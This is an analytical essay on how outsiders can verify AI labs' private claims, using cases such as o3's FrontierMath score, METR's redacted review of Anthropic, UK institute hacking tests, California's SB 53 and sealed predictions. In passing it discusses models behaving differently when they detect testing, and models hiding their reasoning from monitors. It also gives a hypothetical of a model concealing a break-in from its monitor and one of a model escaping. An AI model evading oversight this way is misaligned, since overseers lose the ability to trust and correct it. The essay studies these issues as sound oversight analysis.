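When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best earlier score was 2%. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test until the company released o3 the following April. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, published its own, lower results on 18 April. Epoch's score for the released model was about 10%.

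Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, let the model reason for longer, or tested it on different problems. The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI may have used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a newer set of 290. The released model scored 10% on the newer set, which is 29 problems. Even if the newer set included all 180 older problems, and all 29 solved problems were among them, the model would have scored only 16% on the older set.

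The rest of the gap was probably due to the model and its settings. OpenAI had said at the launch that the high score came from letting o3 use a lot of computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, concluded that the public version was a different model. So the December claim may well have been true of a system that customers never got. Someone who read "o3 scores 25%" and expected the released model to match it would still have been misled.

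Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and commissioned 300 of its problems, and that Epoch had not explained this clearly enough. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI could see many of the problems and solutions before it announced the score. It had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on them, and Epoch had kept a separate set of problems private as a safeguard. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but people who thought FrontierMath was independent didn't know that OpenAI had paid for it.

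The 25% figure was a good guide to where AI was heading. By the end of 2025, the best score on FrontierMath was about 40%. An outsider who had cut the claim to 10% would have been right about the product's score but would have badly underestimated progress over the following year.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. It had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. OpenAI said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for months.

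OpenAI published its model's Olympiad proofs. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it, so outsiders could test the most important part of the claim at once, and the proofs held up under checking. Former medallists, rather than the Olympiad's own graders, had marked them for OpenAI. Outsiders also had to take the company's word that the model had worked under exam conditions and without human help, and they couldn't tell how many attempts it had made.

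Outsiders soon no longer had to rely much on OpenAI's word, because a rival matched the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that scores public predictions, records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also got 35 out of 42, and the Olympiad's graders had officially marked its answers.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, most outsiders could not confirm Logan Graham's claim that the model could find and exploit tens of thousands of software flaws, because the flaws had to stay secret until somebody fixed them.

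The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model the same month. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small company network from start to finish. This was good evidence that the model could turn flaws into working attacks. The institute didn't test Graham's number. The simulated network was also weakly defended, with no staff trying to stop the intruder, so the result couldn't show how the model would do against a company with a competent security team.

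### The record on present capabilities

| Claim | What the company withheld | When outsiders could check | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 writes convincing text and is risky to release (February 2019) | The full model, its data and its training code | August to November 2019 | Convincing text, but no strong evidence of misuse in the first nine months |
| Scaling will keep bringing large gains (2024) | Results for the next models | Leaks in November 2024, then Orion's release in February 2025 | Orion disappointed, but AI kept improving, at first mainly through reasoning |
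| o3 scores about 25% on FrontierMath (December 2024) | The model | April 2025 | About 10% for the released version |
| An unreleased model reaches Olympiad gold standard (July 2025) | The model and details of the run | At once for the proofs, not for the conditions | Sound proofs, and the same score for a rival under official marking |
| Mythos Preview can find and exploit flaws on a huge scale (April 2026) | The model and the unfixed flaws | April 2026, for selected testers | A first complete run through a simulated attack on weak defences |

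Four of these cases include a claim about what a model could already do. Three held up as far as outsiders could test them, and the fourth, about o3, held up only for a version that OpenAI didn't release. No company seems to have invented a result. The problem with the o3 claim was the test conditions, which a headline figure leaves out.

Four cases are too few to say how far to trust such claims in general, and how trustworthy the labs look depends on how one scores the ambiguous o3 claim. In the earlier example, an outsider gave an honest insider's report a 67% chance of being right, so she would expect two or three claims out of four to hold up. Someone else might think such reports are right 95% of the time. If the o3 claim counts as false, so that three of the four were right, the record is 2.3 times as likely at a 67% rate as at 95%. If it counts as true, the record is 4.1 times as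 likely at 95% as at 67%.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Forecasts are harder to score than test results, because they can be early, late or half right. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd went back over forecasts of AI progress, including his own, and compared them with about 18 months of results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, drew on a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers from December 2024, an article he had published in March 2025, and a forecasting panel he joined that August. These are some of the comparisons:

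| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
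| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so the typical panellist's forecasts were even less accurate. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months.

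He gives two reasons for his own early mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the benchmarks. When scores grow by a steady multiple, going from 10% to 20% takes about as long as going from 2% to 4%, but he had half expected the next step after 10% to be 12%.

The scoring is informal, and Todd chose which forecasts to include. The outcomes also aren't independent, because most of them reflect AI improving faster than before. Anyone who guessed that would have looked good on nearly every line of the table, so the leaders' record is closer to one correct call than to six.

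The Forecast Ledger is much harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as wrong. Those four included Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The prediction it marked as right was that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

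The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The Ledger collects the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and checks whether each came true by its deadline, so a forecast that comes true a few months late counts as just as wrong as one that never does. Todd looks at how far off people were. A leader who predicts that something will take one year when it takes two fails the Ledger's test but is much closer than a researcher who predicts 2054.

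Amodei's forecast about code shows the difference. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in 12. A year later, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) started from the expectation that the forecast would look foolish, but concluded that AI might well be generating 90% of new lines of code by then and faulted him mainly for being glib. If that estimate is right, the 90% mark came about six months later than Amodei predicted, which is within Todd's rule.

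### Private evidence or lucky optimism

The leaders may have forecast well because they had seen results that others hadn't. Or they may be people who always expect fast progress and happened to speak before a fast period. We can't tell which from their good record over these 18 months. Suppose a well-informed leader would predict fast progress 90% of the time before a fast period, and an optimist always would. A correct forecast of fast progress is then slightly more likely to come from the optimist.

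A slow period would make it easier to distinguish well-informed leaders from optimists, because only the well-informed should become gloomier. Pretraining in 2024 is the closest example. Altman expected much from Orion before it was tested, and after the results disappointed his own staff, he told the public there was no wall. Narayanan and colleagues add the example of driverless cars, where industry leaders were too optimistic for most of a decade despite having plenty of private test data that should have corrected them. These examples favour optimism as the explanation, though Altman at least had o1, and perhaps early results from o3, to justify his.

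Outsiders who shared the leaders' general view also forecast well without private evidence. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, predicted how AI would do in 2025. They expected fast progress even by the field's standards, and half of them thought machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of machine-learning research, where 1 is the level of human experts, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. "AI 2027", a scenario written outside the labs, also did well, with events so far moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

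In the survey, however, people who expected such machines by 2030 forecast no better than people who expected them later. A good record also didn't guarantee accurate forecasts the next time. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, made forecasts for 2026 in January, and in February she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

The survey also shows how an insider's claim can help an outsider who doesn't fully trust it. The organisers added o3's announced FrontierMath score to the background figures, which raised the starting point from 2% to 24%. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the score when the forecasts began. Epoch's later test suggests 24% was too high for the product, but it was a much better starting point than 2%.

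Leaders have another advantage besides any private evidence, because they can make some of their forecasts come true. Amodei helps decide how much of its code Anthropic hands over to Claude, and Altman helps decide how much OpenAI spends on training. An outsider may have good reason to believe a builder who says a house will be finished by June, even if the builder is no better than anyone else at predicting the housing market.

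The leaders' record seems to come more from taking a public trend seriously than from secret information. Private evidence probably explains some short-range statements, such as Altman's confidence a few weeks before o3. The best forecast about mathematics came from a former insider, Eric Schmidt, who had left Google years earlier. In July 2025 he was one of the few people to predict that AI would soon solve major open problems. Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy", and Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

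### What this does to the 2024 argument

The record weakens the conclusion of the 2024 argument against deferring to insiders more than it weakens the premises. Insiders may well have been only a few months ahead, as Narayanan and colleagues said, since people without private evidence did about as well. But anyone who stopped listening to insiders needed another source of forecasts, and most of the obvious ones, such as superforecasters and surveys of academics, did worse.

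That test is somewhat unfair, because Narayanan and colleagues didn't recommend those replacements. They thought it was impossible to say whether progress would slow down, and asked for a systematic study of a decade of insiders' predictions. Todd covers only 18 months, and an 18-month sample from the driverless-car boom would have made industry leaders' predictions look very poor.

They mainly targeted predictions about society, where the results are mixed. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. This fits the essay's view that useful products and their adoption lag far behind what models can do. Revenue fits that view less well. The 421 forecasters were right about the benchmarks, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure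 was $30.4 billion.

The record therefore supports a fairly mild discount, at least for forecasts of what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. When a leader says six months, an outsider might plan for a year. Outsiders have no such guide for longer forecasts, because few of the predicted dates have passed.

### The record on danger

Warnings of danger have the thinnest record. The GPT-2 post named the right kinds of misuse but was wrong about when they would happen and how bad they would be. Clark thinks this is typical of forecasts about AI risk. He drew the political lesson that people shouldn't use an imagined future danger to justify strict rules now, because governments seldom give back the powers they acquire. He still supported the post's suggestion that governments monitor what AI can do, which is useful whether or not a particular warning comes true.

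Later outsiders have sometimes erred the other way, by underestimating AI. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would go from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Forecasters also predicted that AI would score 62% on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, but the result was 82%.

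The forecasts were less accurate partly because the forecasters gave too much weight to the labs' motives. Many expected labs to avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would bring unwelcome attention. The labs reported high scores anyway. The argument about incentives was sensible, but the forecasters had no good estimate of how strong the incentive was.

The risk ratings are an odd test, though, because OpenAI sets them. When the company raised its rating for biological weapons, that confirmed a forecast about what OpenAI would say, but it didn't independently show that the danger had grown. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal are better evidence, since other people owned the computers. The GPT-2 post hadn't listed this kind of harm, because the worry in 2019 was about what malicious people would do with a model, not what a model might do during its own training.

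### Claims that nobody can score

All these records leave out the claims that outsiders were never able to check, and those may differ from the rest. Suppose a lab's employees make 100 claims about unreleased models, of which 60 are true. The company releases or demonstrates the models behind 40 of the true claims, but it quietly drops most of the disappointing models, so only 10 of the 40 false claims are ever tested. The public record will show that 40 of 50 claims were correct, or 80%, although the employees were right only 60% of the time. Orion was released despite its poor reviews, but outsiders don't know how many similar models were never released. They may also never be able to test Anthropic's Model 2 or its "noticeable improvement".

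If a company withholds a model because criminals would misuse it, and no such crimes follow, the warning may have been false or the precaution may have worked. The more securely the company keeps the model, the less evidence anyone will have to tell which. Outsiders could check the warning about GPT-2 only because OpenAI eventually released the model and students had already reproduced it.

Some forecasts can soon be checked. In an official statement to the US government in March 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of this forecast. AI has since met the standard in mathematics, but the forecast covers most disciplines, and a few months remain.

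The most serious warnings will rarely be settled this way. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported an Anthropic whistleblower's claim that AI could "kill us all" by 2030, and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's opinion that such worries are "made up". If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to confirm that the whistleblower was right. If everyone is alive in 2031, that won't prove much either, because the claim was only that it could happen. Suppose one insider puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and an outsider finds them equally credible. Survival is 90% likely on the first view and 99% likely on the second, so observing it should raise her credence in the second insider from 50% to 52%.

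## Ways to let outsiders check private evidence

Some claims that outsiders can't check today would become checkable if companies showed their evidence to a third party or left a record that people could open later. These methods differ in how much outsiders must still take on trust. A mathematical proof requires the least trust but applies to the narrowest range of claims.

### Proofs from unreleased models

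On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a ball spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved kind of transformation, has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point zero when it acts on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space. The paper constructs an operator that has none. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

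A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. To know that the theorem is true, an outsider has to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement expresses the invariant subspace problem, but she doesn't have to believe anything Anthropic says about its model.

She does rely on Anthropic's account of where the proof came from. Staff may have helped more than they admit, though someone who had solved a problem that had been open for decades would hardly want to give a model the credit. She also can't see the model's failures. The company could have published the same five pages whether the model had solved one open problem out of 500 or 250, so the proof shows how good the model can be at its best, but not how good it usually is.

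It is also very weak evidence about safety. One success shows that a model can do something, but safety depends on what the model does across all the situations it meets. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than 3 times in 10,000. A company that runs the model a million times a day could still have almost 300 failures daily. This bound holds only if the model behaves the same way outside the tests, which is doubtful if it can tell when it is being tested.

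### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A company can also publish its internal measurements and let outsiders interpret them. In November 2026 OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N pieces, the loss, or log-perplexity, is:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first piece before seeing it, and so on up to pₙ for the last piece. With a perplexity of 4, the model's predictions of the next piece are about as uncertain as a guess among four equally likely options.

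The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, their analysis for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the probability a typical model gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

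Other outsiders could then challenge METR's interpretation. gw called the arrival of two years' delayed research the leading explanation, and criticised METR for leaving it out. Readers can judge between them without trusting either, because both used public numbers.

Outsiders have to trust OpenAI's numbers because the code is secret and nobody else can repeat the test. Publishing the code would spoil the test by letting future models train on it. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI's models wrote some of the code, which might make it unusually easy for related models to predict. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small, that a change in how its models divide up text may have affected the scores, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. An outside body could remove some of these doubts by keeping its own secret texts and having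 every lab run its models on them.

Loss also leaves out a great deal. By Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone who had seen only this record would have thought that OpenAI was making no progress while it was developing reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. More recently, loss has broken from its trend while two capability indices haven't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offered a hypothesis on 5 December, which is that differences in how well models use extra output might explain this.

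Besides transparency, Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that none should cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He objected that loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, that labs could game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Kaplan has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts, but readers can assess his objections without trusting him, and the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 supports the first one.

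The exchange also gave outsiders curves from two companies for the first time. Once OpenAI had published its curve, Anthropic would have had to explain not publishing one, and Mowshowitz had already called on Anthropic to publish too. But outsiders can't tell from the curves which company is ahead, because differences in the test text and in how models divide it up also affect the scores.

### How much the new AI forecasts depend on company data

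Private data from an AI company can change outsiders' forecasts, as it did the AI Futures Project's in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason they changed their minds. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace, and from this the forecasters calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

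They then used several methods to predict when AI would be able to replace a company's best human researchers:

| Method | Main input | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress | Recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that AI gives workers | Self-reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research at Anthropic | A graph published by Anthropic | Late 2027 |
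| Relate speedup to capability scores | Self-reports and a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs that match METR's estimate | METR's assessment | February 2027 |

The last prediction moved later when the forecasters also required AI's contribution to have been small in May. Most of these methods depend on figures from a company or from people describing their own work, so their fairly close dates don't amount to five independent confirmations.

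The 80% figure for AI's share is the weakest part. METR called it substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on it. One simple way to estimate AI's part of a doubling in speed is to raise 2 to the power of AI's share, which gives about 1.7 if the share is 80% but only 1.15 if it is 20%. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply got OpenAI's 2024 boost later. Nobody credited coding agents with that earlier boost, so this suspicion is a reason to take the lower number seriously.

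The forecasters' August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), used revenue and the speedup AI gives to software engineers at the labs, and it shortened their forecasts only slightly. An outsider who adopts the November forecast is therefore mostly trusting METR's judgment of Anthropic's data, along with the forecasters' model. Public benchmark scores can't show how much of Anthropic's speedup is due to AI.

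### METR's access to Anthropic

METR can test public models without a company's permission, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues did in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), but it needs the company's help to study unreleased ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

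For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. It used that right to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster.

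This is much better than unexplained silence, because readers at least know which conclusions depend on evidence they can't see. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR hadn't seen everything either. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

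The details METR could publish were still useful. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The METR team wasn't unanimous about the overall figure of two. An insider who told a reporter "we're going twice as fast" would probably have left out these details. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. An outsider who treated that honest impression of productivity as a measure of the company's progress could be badly wrong.

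METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the private report.

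Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace as an important threshold, provided AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing for its share sale, the company said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but had read only the public version of the assessment, so in this case that was enough for an informed reader to dispute the company's position.

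METR has also shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, supported the conclusion.

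A dishonest company would be harder to catch. Although Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR warned at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access also has a reason to be polite, regardless of its fee.

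AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes letting at least ten thousand outside researchers use every model a company still uses internally, under heavy monitoring. The company would also publish its best internal scores and its argument that the models are safe, and staff could criticise that argument in public without prior approval. Readers would no longer have to rely on a single team. The essay accepts that some bad actors would learn about new capabilities sooner, but argues that companies and governments tend to exaggerate this harm, since foreign spies will probably find out anyway.

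### The UK institute's hacking tests

Unlike METR at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute ran OpenAI's models itself. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August, outsiders had only the company's word that the model might have reached the "critical" level for hacking. On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was well protected, and the institute had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

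The institute said the result supported OpenAI's "critical" rating for both models. Outsiders no longer have to trust OpenAI about the main point, but they do have to trust the institute and assume it tested the same models OpenAI rated. During the test, OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The error makes the result somewhat less impressive, but the institute's account is more credible because it disclosed the error. This test was much harder than the institute's earlier test of Mythos Preview, which used a weaker network.

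An outsider can't see exactly how the models broke in, and a responsible tester wouldn't publish instructions. The test also doesn't show whether the models would attack a network without being told to. A second report by the institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. This makes the general worry that staff described to Axios more believable, but it doesn't confirm what they said about particular unreleased models.

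### Legal routes

METR and the institute relied largely on companies' cooperation for access, but a law can require companies to report. Buck Shlegeris cites California's SB 53, which requires large developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from models they use internally. Reports are due every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule. The state receives a summary of the company's own risk assessment, not the test data. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so academics and journalists learn only that the company has to report.

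The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that lies on that subject now risks a penalty. But the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and the damage to its reputation would probably hurt more.

SB 53 also protects covered employees who take evidence of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The danger needn't involve a crime, which fills part of the gap described in the 2024 Right to Warn letter. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents, so a recruiter or a product engineer may not qualify. It doesn't cover conversations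 with reporters either, so it would have been little help to the people who spoke to Mills.

A whistleblower can show an official documents that she couldn't publish, but the public sees only what the official does in response, if anything. If a regulator hears a complaint and does nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the complaint was weak or the regulator was ineffective.

Evaluators inside the labs could look for problems without waiting for an employee to complain. Amodei proposed them in November, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. An evaluator working beside staff could hear about a test that never reached a formal report, or notice when a company tested a model repeatedly and reported only the best run. METR's weeks at Anthropic give some idea of how this might work, but a legal right of access would matter most at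 a company less willing to cooperate. Outsiders would have to trust the evaluators, who might hope to work for the lab later, as Karpf fears. A rule letting evaluators tell the public when a company had withheld something from them would reduce that problem with little risk to trade secrets.

The US government already has its own way to check private evidence, but outsiders know hardly anything about it. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, argues that the resulting system is not so voluntary in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In November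 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose details of the framework.

Someone who sees a model return to the market after such a delay can't tell whether it passed a demanding test, the company changed it, or the company and the government made a deal. She has to trust both without knowing what standard they applied. The administration could publish the list of tests and the pass marks without revealing any company's results, and a release would then be real evidence about the model.

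### Sealed predictions

An insider who can't reveal evidence now may be able to prove later that he had it. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv" to claim a discovery without giving it away. Two years later he revealed that they could be rearranged into "ut tensio, sic vis", Latin for "as the extension, so the force", now known as Hooke's law of springs.

A lab employee could use a hash function to commit to a prediction without revealing it yet. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that gives it too. The employee could write, "By 30 June the company will disclose that a model hid a break-in from its monitor," add some random characters, and publish the hash of the whole text. Without the random characters, a reader could discover the prediction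 by hashing thousands of likely ones until one matched. In July the employee would publish the text, including the random characters, and anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that the wording had not changed.

Outsiders learn nothing from the string until the insider opens it. After that, they don't have to trust his memory or his honesty about what he predicted, but they need to know how many predictions he sealed. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and someone who seals all of them can later open the one that turned out to be right and keep quiet about the rest. The insider should therefore announce in advance how many predictions he is making and when he will open them, and readers should count any he leaves sealed as wrong.

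Several sealed predictions could give a speaker the track record that uncheckable claims never provide. If a person with real inside evidence would get each prediction right 90% of the time, and a person without it 30% of the time, each correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of 3. Five correct predictions on unrelated questions have a combined ratio of 243, which would raise an outsider's credence that the speaker has such evidence from 20% to 98%. Each wrong prediction would divide the odds by 7.

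The method won't work if the insider's contract forbids him to open his sealed prediction, so a company that wants its staff to be believed would have to give permission beforehand. It is also too slow for an emergency. A sealed warning that a model will escape next week can help outsiders decide afterwards whom to believe, but it doesn't help anyone stop the escape.

### Bets

A bet gives outsiders some information straight away. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 20 cents and an insider is 67% confident of the event, he expects to gain 47 cents per contract. His buying pushes the price up, which signals to other people that somebody is confident, even if they never find out who he is or what he has seen. But the buyer may be mistaken or may be trying to move the price.

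The Information reported that AI companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information, at a time when wagers on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. The companies have good reasons to stop them, since these employees profit from company secrets at the expense of other traders, and someone who has bet on a release date may be able to influence it. But a successful ban makes the market price less informative, because it removes the best-informed traders. A company could avoid most of these problems by letting staff bet play money on questions that outsiders choose and then publishing the odds.

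Even well-informed traders in a prediction market forecast only the event defined in the contract. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket at one point gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing within the next year that it had developed AGI. Those odds are a forecast of what the company will say, and OpenAI could announce AGI too early or keep it secret.

Someone betting on human extinction has to be paid in advance, because nobody could collect afterward. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here at the start of 2030. For someone who values the money equally at both dates, taking the $100 makes sense only if they think the chance of extinction by then is at least 50%. A lab employee could make the same bet without disclosing any secret, but $100 is very little on a lab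 salary. Outsiders would learn much more about what the employee believes from a bet of a year's pay.
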